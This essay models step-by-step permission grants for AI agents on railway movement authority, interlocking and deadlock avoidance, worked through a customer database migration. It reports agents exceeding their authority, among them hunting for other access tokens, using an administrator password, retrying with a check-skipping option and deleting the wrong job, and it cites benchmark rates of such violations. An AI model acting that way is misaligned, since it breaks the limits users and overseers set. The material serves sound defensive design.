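# Step-by-Step Permission for AI Agents, Modeled on Railway Movement Authority

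## The problem of the half-reviewed plan and why railways faced it first

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by acting on other computer systems as well as by writing text. One way to control an agent is step-by-step permission, in which a reviewer permits the first part of the agent's plan and the agent carries out that part and stops. The agent continues only after the reviewer has read and permitted more of the plan. Railways have run trains on much the same principle since the nineteenth century. They call the permission a movement authority. It lets one train travel to a stated point, and the train may not pass that point until the railway extends the authority.

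A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. When the model writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, the harness runs the tool and returns the result. The model then works out what to do next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

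One tool call may read a file and change nothing. Another may have an effect, meaning a lasting change outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion. The common protocols for connecting agents to tools leave open whether an action is safe to carry out once an agent has proposed it, as Fatmi points out in *Faramesh* (2026). Somebody has to settle that separately, and with a long plan it becomes awkward. Take a company that has an agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The plan has six steps:

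1. Read the old database's structure.
2. Copy the data into the new database.
3. Compare the two copies.
4. Send live traffic to the new database.
5. Email the customers about the change.
6. Delete the old database.

A reviewer has checked steps 1 to 3 and is satisfied with them. Nobody has yet checked steps 4 to 6, the ones customers would notice. Copying a large database can take hours, and the reviewer could read the rest of the plan in that time if there were a sound way to let the agent start.

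### Three ways of permitting an agent

The simplest arrangement is to approve the whole plan and let the agent run it to the end. Users do seem to read plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39% of plans and 3% of requests to permit a single action. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely, though part of it may exist only because a plan offers more to disagree with.

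Much of a plan does not exist yet when the reviewer reads it. In an extreme case from UT Austin lecture slides, someone gives an agent working credentials and tells it to fix grades and notify everyone. The agent finds out which grades to change, what values to enter, whom to notify and how to undo the work only while it is running. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also points out that agents, unlike simpler uses of tools, form intermediate plans and adapt as observations arrive. In the database example, a reviewer who can only approve or reject all six steps together must either delay the copying until someone has settled step 6 or approve an email that nobody has written.

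Approving every step avoids this but constantly interrupts the user. Before Claude Code had an automated check, it asked permission by default for every file it wrote and every command it ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a user could not start a large task and walk away. A six-step plan would require far more than six permission requests, since copying a database alone may take dozens of commands.

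People who face that many questions stop reading them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the prompts, though most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading. Anthropic tested this in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they worked in a mock environment with no project of their own to lose, but that alone would not explain why refusals were less common later in a session.

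The third arrangement is a set of standing rules that specify in advance which actions the agent may take, must ask about or may never take. Once written, the rules require no further attention, so people write them broadly. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command (an instruction to the operating system). About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed whole interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. In the migration, a rule that lets the agent run database commands would allow both the copying in step 2 and the deletion in step 6, however far the review has got.

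Anthropic's own remedy is a classifier, a second model that judges risky actions before they run. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of a harder set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent to the action. The same mistake can happen with a half-reviewed plan, when approval of the copying is taken as approval of everything after it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and replacing a live customer database is surely one.

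The reviewer of the migration needs to be able to issue a grant, which is permission for named steps on named targets, ending at a limit, in this case step 3. A crude way to do this is to have the agent submit a plan that stops at step 3, then submit another plan. Railways have worked out a more detailed approach, for physical reasons.

### Why trains need permission in advance

Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. Pachl (2021), in *Railway Signalling Principles*, puts the static friction at about an eighth of that in road traffic, and the maximum braking force for a given weight falls in the same proportion. When friction is the only constraint, the shortest stopping distance from a speed v is v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A train therefore needs about eight times the distance a car needs to stop from the same speed, such as 400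 metres instead of 50. Doubling the speed quadruples both distances. A train driver who brakes only after seeing an obstacle often cannot stop in time.

Early railways relied on policemen posted along the line with flags. Accidents continued because, according to the signalling company Hitachi Rail, the policemen could report only what they could see. Eyesight is still enough at low speed. In shunting, which means moving vehicles around a station or yard, the driver goes slowly enough to stop short of anything that appears, and may even enter track that other vehicles occupy.

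Most railways control faster movements by dividing the line into blocks, which are sections of track that only one train may occupy at a time. A signal at the entrance to each block shows the driver whether to go in. A driver who first learned of a stop signal on reaching it would run past it, so railways also place a warning at least a braking distance before the signal.

Points are the movable rails that lead a train from one track to another. They can be set the wrong way, shift under a train, or bring two trains onto the same piece of line. Interlocking is the logic that guards against these dangers by blocking a train's route unless the track is clear, the points are locked in the right position, and no conflicting route is set.

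The railway can issue a movement authority only after that. *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023), published by the European Union's railway agency (ERA), covers the EU's common train control system. It defines a movement authority as permission to run to a specific location within the constraints of the infrastructure. The train's target speed is zero where the authority ends. The driver may receive the authority from a lineside signal, a cab display, or a written or spoken instruction.

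Engineers also build this equipment to be fail-safe, so that any fault they expect leaves it in a safe state, which usually means that trains stop. In a track circuit, for example, a current runs through the rails of a section to a detector at the far end. When a train enters, its axles short-circuit the rails, the detector loses the current, and the section counts as occupied. A broken wire also cuts off the current, so trains are kept out of the section even if it is empty.

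Pachl explains that a train needs two kinds of authority: a timetable, which covers the whole journey along a set route, and a movement authority for every section of track on the way. It can hold a timetable for the entire line and a movement authority for only the next few kilometres. The migration's reviewer wants something similar but has not agreed to steps 4 to 6 at all, whereas the railway agrees to the whole journey before the train leaves and withholds only permission to enter each section of track.

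### Who has compared the two

Few writers have compared AI agents with railway signalling. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) borrows from Japanese fare gates and the ride control of high-speed trains, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the railway as one of four models for stopping a system. The direct comparison comes from *The Execution Gap in Safety-Critical Systems*, an undated essay by Yountae Kim, whose writing archive is called Luralain.

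Kim starts with the dispatch order, which authorises a train to move. Before the train moves, another train may occupy the route, the points may shift, or a worker may step onto the track, so an order that was right when the dispatcher gave it may no longer fit conditions on the line. Railways therefore put a second check between order and movement. When the signal is about to clear, interlocking tests the route in its present state. If the test fails, the signal stays at stop and the train does not move, though the order remains valid as a record of what someone decided.

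AI agents are one of Kim's three modern cases, along with automated workflows and software releases. An agent receives its permissions when someone issues its credentials, but it may use them much later, when the facts behind them no longer hold. In a companion essay, Luralain's *Approval Is Time-Bound Consent*, someone such as a manager approves an action at 10:14, and the system carries it out at 10:47. In those thirty-three minutes, the approver may have lost the right to approve it, or an account balance may have changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* supports the premise that authority can become inappropriate without any change in the agent itself.

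Kim draws a narrow claim from the railway. The Luralain essay argues that approval and permission to execute now are different things, and that the gap between them needs its own layer of control. It expressly does not recommend railway signalling for AI systems. The claim seems right, and it would apply to the migration even if the reviewer had read every step. If someone approves step 4 on Monday because the copies match, that approval does not cover running the step on Tuesday, when new orders may have reached only the old database.

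The essay is weak evidence because Kim analyses no particular accident and measures nothing. The argument rests on structural similarity alone. Kim also has a commercial interest in the subject. The essay appears in *FO Lens*, a series from Foresight Oversight, which Kim founded and which has a product for controlling actions at the moment of execution.

Kim also leaves out the locking that interlocking does. According to Pachl, it checks the points and then keeps them locked until the train has cleared them. A software check often locks nothing, so an agent can confirm that the two copies match, and another program can write to the old database before the agent switches the traffic a second later. Checking at the last moment narrows Kim's gap, but closing it requires a lock.

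The essay does not cover plans that a reviewer has read only in part. Kim assumes the whole plan was approved and asks whether that approval still holds. Steps 4 to 6 were never approved, so they have no approval that could have expired. The idea of permitting steps 1 to 3 and extending the permission later comes from the railway movement authority, which Kim does not discuss. Applying it to AI agents is an inference from how trains run.

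### Where the likeness is weakest

The inference must hold despite some large differences between trains and agents. A train needs permission in advance because it cannot stop in time. An agent can usually stop between two tool calls, but there are two other reasons to grant it permission in advance. It works faster than a reviewer reads, so permission covering several steps saves it from waiting at each one. Some of its actions, such as sending the email in step 5, also cannot be undone.

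Stopping is also simpler on rails, because a stopped train is usually safe. An agent that stops halfway through step 4 may leave some customers on the new database and some on the old, with each database collecting changes that the other lacks.

But the greatest difference is that signalling engineers know the whole track layout beforehand. They can list every route through a station in a table, with the points it needs and the routes it conflicts with, and a train cannot steer itself onto a route that the table omits. Agents lack the fixed boundaries of traditional software. They can discover other agents and start working with them while running, so *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls it impractical to govern their authorization with methods that assume a predefined set of states.

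In practice, agents take steps that nobody planned. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal log of incidents. One agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another, whose user had said "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. When a deployment failed a preliminary check, a third agent tried again with an option that skips the check. These agents were trying to finish the work and had no hostile aim.

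The migration could go wrong like this even within the steps the reviewer has read. In step 2, for example, the agent's account might not have permission to read one of the tables. If the agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, it could use it to complete the copy. A train can't do the equivalent, because it can only run on track that already exists. A limit at step 3 would not stop the agent, because it is still on step 2 and the reviewer did approve copying the data.

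## Granting permission up to a limit and extending it

To rule out such detours, a grant must specify the stopping point, what the agent may access or change before reaching it, and which account the agent may use. Railways have a similar need, because the distance a train may travel does not determine which track to keep clear for it.

A recent design for this comes from *Traffic CS Technical Design Decisions* (May 2026), a draft by Europe's Rail, the EU's partnership for railway research. It covers normal running on future lines where a movement authority can end anywhere along the track, instead of only at the end of a block. One reviewer withheld approval because there had been too little time to read the draft thoroughly.

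### How a railway reserves track for a train

The design centres on the movement permission, a record that reserves track for one train. Its permission extent is the stretch the train may run over, and the movement authority ends where that stretch ends. The risk buffer is a further stretch past that point, which the railway keeps clear in case the brakes work less well than expected. The buffer's length can depend on the train's speed, the gradient and the grip between wheel and rail. The reserved path is all the track the railway sets aside for the train, and it can match the extent and the buffer exactly or continue beyond them. A risk path is a route along which a vehicle moving without permission could hit the train from the side. The railway must normally close off every risk path, for instance by setting points to turn such a vehicle away, or refuse the permission.

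A computer planning system follows the traffic plan and requests track for a train, and a separate protection system grants or refuses the request. For a train waiting at a platform, the planning system works out which points the journey needs and orders them into position ahead of time, unless another train's permission already holds them. It then sends a request with the path and speed, either to open a new permission or to extend one the train already has.

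The protection system checks the request against its safety rules. If the request breaks a rule, the system rejects it, reports the reason and leaves the train's existing permission unchanged. Otherwise, it secures the track and stores the permission before sending the train a movement authority. As the train reports that its rear has moved on, the system releases the track behind it, but any claim another train has on that track stays in force.

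James and Roggenbach (2014), in *Encapsulating Formal Methods within Domain Specific Languages*, reduce this cycle to two rules. A train starts with no authority, and each successful request adds a route to that authority. As it travels, it gives up the track it no longer needs. In their example, a train pulls into a platform and releases the points behind it while still standing on the rest of its route. A second train then uses those points to reach the other platform and overtake.

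Reserving the track and telling the train to go are separate acts. EU Rail defines the movement permission as an allocation of track and expressly not as an "allowance to proceed". If the radio fails and the authority cannot reach the train, the train is delayed but safe, because the permission remains and no conflicting train can use the track.

The separation also lets the railway reserve track further ahead than the train has permission to run. The draft leaves open whether the search for risk paths must cover the whole reserved path or only the permission extent and the buffer, and a reviewer has asked the group in a comment to agree on an answer.

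### The same parts in a grant

Applying this design to agents is an inference, since EU Rail wrote it for trains and did not test it on software. Wang, who borrowed from Japanese fare gates, also separates approving an action from admitting it for execution, and warns that no safety guarantee transfers from the railway.

In a grant, the permission extent becomes a list of steps ending at the limit. The reserved path becomes the databases, accounts and other resources that the system holds for the agent. For the migration, the company could book its traffic router for Saturday night while the agent is still permitted to act only up to step 3. The booking would keep other teams from changing the router that night but would not permit the agent to use it. If the reviewer then rejected step 4, the company would cancel the booking and have nothing to undo.

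The risk buffer is harder to apply to an agent, which has no momentum but can start jobs that keep running after it stops. If the comparison in step 3 runs in the background, both databases must stay reserved until it ends. Engineers can calculate how far a train might overrun, but they often have to guess how long a database job will run. The equivalent of a risk path is another program that could reach the reserved databases, such as a nightly job that writes to the new one. The system has to check for such conflicts before it issues the grant.

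Good evidence supports writing the targets down. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic permission checkers of three programming agents: Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the checker approved the deletion. Across the operations tasks, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned.

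The researchers then added a statement to each request naming the environment, the owner and usually the software component that the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. The researchers took these statements from the answer key used to mark the actions, so the results apply when the whole scope is written down, and a busy reviewer would probably leave something out.

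Naming exact targets seems to help the agents too. They proposed an out-of-scope action in at most 3% of requests that named the target, compared with 34–63% of requests that gave a range of tickets.

For the migration, the record of the grant could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Customer database migration, version 1 |
| Agent | The migration agent, in this session only |
| Steps and limit | Steps 1 to 3; stop after step 3 |
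| Old database | Read only |
| New database | Write during step 2; read during steps 2 and 3 |
| Account | The migration account and no other |
| Reserved ahead | Traffic router, Saturday 22:00 to 24:00 |
| Confirmation | Reviewer's name, time, and the text of the steps approved |
| Uses | Each step once |
| Valid | Friday 09:00 to Friday 21:00 |

The procedure that uses the record can be short. A new grant starts with its limit at zero, so opening a grant and extending one are the same operation, as in James and Roggenbach's rules.

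```
request(grant, new_limit):
    new_steps = the steps after grant.limit, up to new_limit
    problem = check(new_steps)
    if there is a problem:
        refuse, report the problem, leave the grant as it was
    else:
        extend(grant, new_steps)

check(new_steps):
    look for a step that no reviewer has confirmed
    look for a target that another task has reserved

extend(grant, new_steps):
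    reserve the targets of new_steps
    grant.limit = the last of new_steps
    tell the agent its new limit
    if the agent is waiting at its old limit: start the next step

before_each_call(grant, call):
    allow the call only if the grant is in date and lists this
    operation, target and account for the current step

release(grant):    # once the target system confirms the step is done
    withdraw any access that the remaining granted steps do not need
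    if the current step is before the limit: start the next step
    else: allow no more calls
```

The check and the extension must run as one indivisible operation. Otherwise two tasks could both find a database free and both reserve it. The system must also track the current step itself, because an agent could label a call from step 4 as part of step 3.

On Friday morning, the harness requests a limit of 3. The request succeeds because the reviewer has confirmed all three steps and no other task holds the databases. The agent reads the old database's structure, but during step 2 it finds that the migration account cannot read one of the tables. It tries the administrator's password from the configuration file, and the harness blocks the call because the record lists only the migration account. The agent reports the problem, and the reviewer adds read access to that one table without changing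 the limit.

When the new database confirms that the copy is complete, the system withdraws the agent's write access. In step 3 the agent can therefore compare the copies but cannot alter the new one to make them match. If rows are missing, it has to ask for step 2 to be reopened, which takes some time. If the copies match and the agent tries to switch the live traffic, the harness blocks the call because the router is not among the targets for step 3, and the agent waits at its limit. If the reviewer has approved the switch by then but nobody has written the customer email, a new request can move the limit to step 4 and no further.

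Several proposals for agents contain parts of this arrangement. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that the first grant must leave room for useful discovery while limiting what can follow. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a system similar to a railway extension. When an agent lacks authority for an action, the system asks the user for the smallest addition that would allow it, and keeps the authority that a change in instructions does not affect. The reviewer's addition of a single table works the same way.

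Plans also change between extensions. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking only the parts a change affects, but notes that rechecking the entire plan may be better when the plan is small, as a six-step plan surely is.

### Making one approval count once

A grant should also fix how often the agent may carry out a step. Railways faced a version of this problem on single-track lines, where trains in both directions share the track. On some of them, a driver may enter a section only with its token, a physical object such as a staff or a key. As Pachl explains, the electric version stores a fixed number of tokens in two instruments, one at each end of the section. Once one token is out, the rest stay locked in both instruments until someone returns it. Two trains therefore cannot hold tokens for the same section at once,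 even if the signallers at the two ends make a mistake.

Software also often uses single-use tokens, but usually with a weaker rule. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give the example of an agent with approval to transfer $500. The system issues a token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation message gets lost, so the agent asks again. Because the first token is spent, the system issues a second, and the agent sends another $500. The user's single approval has led to two transfers, even though each token was used only once. The electric token avoids this because its lock depends on how many tokens are missing for the whole section, a count that a system lacks if it records only which tokens are spent.

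Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the approval itself. The record contains:

- the action, meaning the user, the exact operation, all its inputs and the target
- the confirmation, meaning the particular occasion on which the user approved it
- the budget, which is the number of times the action may happen
- the context, which includes the program that may carry it out, the session and the task
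- the validity interval, with a start and an end

The database allows only one record for each pair of action and confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record with its remaining budget. Starting a new session or handing the job to another agent does not create a second record.

Each use moves through the states Issued, Prepared and Committed. The move to Prepared is indivisible, so if several agents try to spend the same use at once, only one succeeds. It also produces a fixed key, which the agent sends along with the action. If no reply comes, the agent retries with the same key, and the receiving service recognises the key and returns the earlier result without acting again. For a budget of b, this gives

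effects ≤ uses started ≤ uses issued ≤ b.

The first inequality holds only if the receiving service recognises repeated keys. When the researchers used a service that did not, duplicate effects appeared.

Xu and colleagues tested how often agents ask twice by running models from three families on 282 high-risk actions and making the outcome uncertain in four ways. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was highest when confirmations were lost (58%), followed by timeouts (46%). A system that tracked only spent tokens issued a new one every time. CapLease had no failures on any of the 282 actions in tests that included reissued tokens, simultaneous use, crashes and replayed confirmations. It added an average of 0.92 milliseconds per action, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

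A version that kept the same records on a server and gave the agent only a reference to them did equally well, so the protection comes from the stored record, whatever form the token takes. The protection also depends on correct information about the tools. When the researchers mislabelled tools that make changes as read-only, unsafe actions went through in 97% of the test cases.

Their tests also support telling the agent why a request failed, as EU Rail's design does for its planning system. In 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 when refused without explanation, 37 when given structured feedback, and 55 when the reason for the refusal guided new plans.

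CapLease permits individual actions and does not set a point in a plan up to which an agent may proceed. In the migration, it would suit the traffic switch, the email and the deletion, because repeating any of them could do harm and a reviewer can specify the exact action. It would suit the copying less well, because dozens of commands would each need their own confirmation. A list of permitted operations and targets is more practical for that step.

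### Who enforces the limit

Careful records cannot prevent a collision if a train runs past the end of its authority. James and Roggenbach set out to prove that a track layout never gives two trains overlapping authorities, but they point out that this rules out collisions only if trains stay within their authorities. A token has the same weakness, because it does not physically stop a driver from setting off without it.

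Many railways therefore use automatic train protection, equipment that applies the brakes if a train violates its limit. In the simplest level of the European system, when a train approaches a stop signal, a transponder in the track sends it the data for a braking curve. The onboard computer makes the train follow this curve down to a low speed. If the driver still passes the signal, the computer applies the emergency brake and the train stops within a safety distance beyond it. Pachl notes that some railways have no such equipment or only very simple kinds, so keeping to the limit sometimes depends on the driver.

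An agent whose limit exists only in its prompt is in the same position as that driver. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents keep to such limits. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised, and developed them into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. No access control blocked the forbidden action, and the agent could always finish the task without taking that action. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked.

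The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, violations were more common under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). This fits Anthropic's incidents, in which agents overstepped while trying to finish the work. A language model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 97.

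Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised. They built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agents to overstep, so everyday tasks may well go wrong less often. On the other hand, they counted only violations they had specified beforehand, and their tasks were short. An agent has more opportunities to overstep during a migration that lasts all day.

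Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task, but it may partly reflect which situations prompt an agent to ask. It is still a reason to give agents an easy way to request an extension.

Clearer instructions can help a great deal. When Yang and colleagues repeated 128 operations tasks with the scope written into the request, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. These were routine jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files, so the result may not hold when an agent meets an obstacle. A prompt also cannot stop an agent that ignores it.

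The UT Austin slides list three places where software can enforce a limit. The harness can allow, question or refuse a tool call. The operating system can restrict which files and resources running code can reach. The application that receives an action can refuse to carry it out. The harness can check the command that starts a script but may not detect what the script then does. The operating system can contain the script but cannot check whether a grade is correct.

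The receiving application is therefore the best place to stop the most harmful actions, and *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes that it check the agent's authority at the moment the effect occurs. For the migration, the database administrator could deny the migration account permission to delete the old database. A script containing the delete command would then fail even if the harness had let it run. The agent could bypass this protection with the administrator's password, so the password should not be in a file the agent can read.

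## Checking that a permitted step does not conflict with anything else

Before extending a grant, the procedure above checks whether another task has reserved the same targets. That check is too simple once two agents work side by side. Suppose the company has a second agent that runs the monthly billing on the same two databases. It has four steps:

- **A:** Read the customer records in the old database.
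- **B:** Write the month's charges to the old database.
- **C:** Write the invoices to the new database, where the company already keeps its invoice archive.
- **D:** Read the invoices from the new database and email them.

Some of these steps can safely run alongside the migration and others cannot. Railways settle the same question with interlocking.

### How interlocking clears a signal

A signaller or a computer requests a route, which is a path from one signal to the next. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015) describes a Belgian system in which the interlocking first checks that no other route has reserved the track or points on that path. It then moves the points and compares their reported position with the one it ordered. The interlocking blocks any further command to move the points, and a mechanical lock holds the rails still under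 the train.

Locked points exclude some conflicting routes automatically, because two routes that need the same points in opposite positions cannot both be set. But two trains heading for the same station track from opposite ends may not need any points in different positions, so engineers have to enter that conflict separately. Pachl gives a locking table for a small junction with five sets of points and twelve routes. Each row lists the point positions for one route and the other routes it excludes. One route excludes seven of the other eleven.

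The interlocking must also protect the route from vehicles entering from the side. The weakest method is a staff rule against using the neighbouring track. A stop signal is better, but it only works on a vehicle with a driver. Railways need stronger protection against parked wagons that might roll away, either points that turn them aside or a derailer, which throws a vehicle off the rails before it reaches the route.

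Once the detectors show that the track is empty, the signal clears. It returns to stop when the train has started along the route. The interlocking then releases the pieces of track behind the train in order.

Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, expresses the main conditions as a formula. For a route r,

safe(r) = locked(r) ∧ points_ok(r) ∧ unoccupied(r) ∧ ¬in_conflict(r)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Here, locked(r) means that the interlocking has reserved the route for a train. Two routes conflict if they share any piece of track, and in_conflict(r) is true if another locked route conflicts with r. For every signal s,

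proceed(s) → there is a route r such that entry(s, r) ∧ safe(r)

Under this formula, a signal may show proceed only if it leads into a safe route. The formula does not cover side protection, which would need a fifth condition. The arrow also works in one direction only, so a signal that stays red forever satisfies the formula but is useless.

### A locking table for two agents

By analogy, the condition for starting a step k of an agent's plan could be

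may_start(k) → confirmed(k) ∧ reserved(k) ∧ ready(k) ∧ idle(k) ∧ guarded(k) ∧ ¬in_conflict(k)

The check requires that a reviewer has confirmed the step and that the system has reserved the step's targets. The targets must be in the state the step needs, with no earlier job still running on them and no outside program able to interfere. No other agent may hold a grant for a conflicting step.

A common rule for databases decides most of the conflicts. As Bellovin (2006) explains, any number of readers may share a database, but a writer must wait until they have all finished. Applied to the two agents, the rule gives this table, apart from the entry for step 4:

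| Migration step | Old database | New database | Billing steps excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the structure | Read | – | B |
| 2. Copy the data | Read | Write | B, C, D |
| 3. Compare the copies | Read | Read | B, C |
| 4. Switch the traffic | – | – | A, B |
| 5. Email the customers | – | Read | C |
| 6. Delete the old database | Write | – | A, B |

The table excludes 11 of the 24 possible pairs. The two in row 4 resemble the trains approaching from opposite ends. The switch changes only the traffic router, and steps A and B use only the old database, so the switch shares no target with them. But if the switch happens while the billing agent is writing charges, those charges end up in a database that customers no longer use. A general rule about readers and writers would not exclude these two pairs, so someone who understands the business has to add them.

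Other entries are stricter than they need to be. Writing charges does not change the structure of the old database, so steps 1 and B could probably run at the same time. The company could allow this by reserving individual tables instead of whole databases. Similarly, railways can detect trains separately on neighbouring points so that trains can use parallel routes at the same time.

The company could ask other teams not to run programs outside the scheme, such as the nightly job, but someone may forget. A reservation works only on programs that check for it before writing, much as a stop signal works only if the driver obeys it. Withdrawing the nightly job's write access prevents it from writing even if it does not check for a reservation.

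### How permitted steps can end in deadlock

Suppose the system grants each agent one step at a time and checks every request against the table:

1. The migration agent finishes copying the data. It gives up the old database but keeps the new one reserved, because another program's changes could spoil the comparison.
2. The billing agent receives grants for steps A and B, since nobody else holds the old database. It keeps that database reserved until the invoices are written, so that no customer record changes between the charge and the invoice.
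3. The migration agent requests step 3, but it cannot read the old database while the billing agent holds it.
4. The billing agent requests step C, but it cannot write to the new database while the migration agent holds it.

Every grant passed its check, yet neither agent can continue, a situation called deadlock. *Deadlock*, a set of University of Auckland course notes, points out that breaking one means forcing a process to depart from its program, so some damage is inevitable. Here, either the billing agent must give up the old database before invoicing its charges, or the migration agent must let another program change its unchecked copy. Two trains can get stuck the same way on a single-track line if each stands on the track the other needs. Eriksson's formula would still hold in that case because every signal would be red.

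The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called this problem the deadly embrace in *Cooperating sequential processes* (1965) and proposed the banker's algorithm to prevent it. The algorithm is named after a banker with limited cash whose customers each state in advance the most they will need to borrow. Before making a loan, the banker checks that every customer could still, in some order, borrow up to their stated maximum, finish and repay. If no such order exists, the customer asking for the loan has to wait.

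To apply this to the two agents, treat each database as a single item that only one agent can hold. This ignores shared reading but keeps the arithmetic short. The pairs below give the old database first and the new database second, and both agents have declared that they will need both. The billing agent is requesting step A:

| | Before the request | If the system granted it |
|---|---|---|
| Migration agent holds | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
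| Migration agent may still need | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Billing agent holds | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Billing agent may still need | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Free | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the right-hand column, nothing is free and both agents may still need something, so neither is certain to finish. So the algorithm makes the billing agent wait. In the left-hand column, the migration agent can take the old database, make its comparison and release both databases, and then the billing agent can run. The algorithm is cautious, because the right-hand column is not yet a deadlock and the billing agent might have released the old database early.

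The result depends on what the agents declare they need. If the billing agent had declared only the old database, the algorithm would have treated it as able to finish without the new one and granted step A. The agents would then have deadlocked when the billing agent requested step C. The system therefore needs a list of the targets that the unreviewed steps will use, but no other details of those steps. A program could extract this list from steps 4 to 6 before a reviewer has decided whether to accept them. If an agent has not yet worked out its later steps, it must declare everything it might need. An agent that declares every database in the company would make the others wait much more often.

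The algorithm also depends on each agent finishing and giving everything back once it has what it needs, but an agent with a half-reviewed plan can't finish until the reviewer approves more steps. If the reviewer goes home on Friday, the agent may hold the new database until Monday. The company could require agents to release everything at the limit, but then the copy might be out of date by the time the reviewer returns.

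A simpler remedy is to reserve resources ahead, as a railway reserves a train's path. A single grant for steps 1 to 3 reserves both databases at once, so the two agents cannot each take one. The Saturday booking likewise reserves the router, but does not give permission to use it. Reserving ahead removes the need to search for an order in which every agent can finish, but it leaves resources idle. If the company reserved both databases from Friday at 09:00 until the router booking ends at midnight on Saturday, the billing agent could not start step B or C for 39 hours. The banker's algorithm would let the agent use a free database during that time whenever it was safe.

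Some railways make reservations flexible so that they block fewer other trains. Pachl describes the swinging overlap, in which the interlocking can move the reserved stretch beyond a signal to another track without cancelling the train's route. Similarly, the company could move the router booking to Sunday without cancelling the grant. Some railways also let two routes share an overlap because they assume two trains will never overrun at the same time. That assumption may be less reliable for two agents that use the same model and could make the same mistake.

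### What engineers prove about an interlocking

Each station has its own interlocking rules, and one missing condition can be dangerous. In Eriksson's example, the rules for one signal omit the check that a track is empty. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, finds that the signal can therefore be green while a train is standing on that track.

Errors that depend on several commands arriving together are harder to find by testing. Busard and colleagues looked for them with model checking, in which a program searches every state a model can reach for violations of stated properties. They modelled Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes and seven sets of points, and simulated two trains moving through it. In less than 15 minutes, they checked 132 properties that had to hold in every state, such as that the trains never collide and that points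 never move under a train. Checking another seven properties, about what must follow from a given state, took about 100 hours with the standard method and 10 hours with their own.

When the researchers deliberately left out a lock, the program found a sequence of movements that ended in a collision. They had written the properties from the track layout rather than the station's rules, so the same mistake was less likely to appear in both. Someone checking the agents' locking table should likewise work from what the steps do to the databases.

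The proof covers only the model, which assumes that trains obey signals and that a single interlocking controls the whole area. Busard and colleagues left out train speed, level crossings and the special locks against head-on movements. They also did not verify that every train entering a route eventually leaves it, so their results do not rule out a deadlock.

Large stations have too many states for this method to be practical. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of potentially reachable states at around 2^2,000. The team's tool, SafeCap, instead proves that each rule holds when the system starts and that no single update can break it. With 55 rules and about 10,000 possible updates, this requires roughly 550,000 small proofs. The slowest of three recent projects, with 190 routes, took 265 seconds.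 The team had used SafeCap on 26 British interlockings, 20 of them in commercial projects. It found real errors but also raised some false alarms.

Iliasov and colleagues consider it "almost hopeless" to prove the strict absence of collisions, because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and trains sometimes have to share a platform. SafeCap therefore checks whether an interlocking follows established signalling principles. Its results also depend on engineers having installed and wired the equipment as the plans show. At the time, SafeCap supplemented manual checks.

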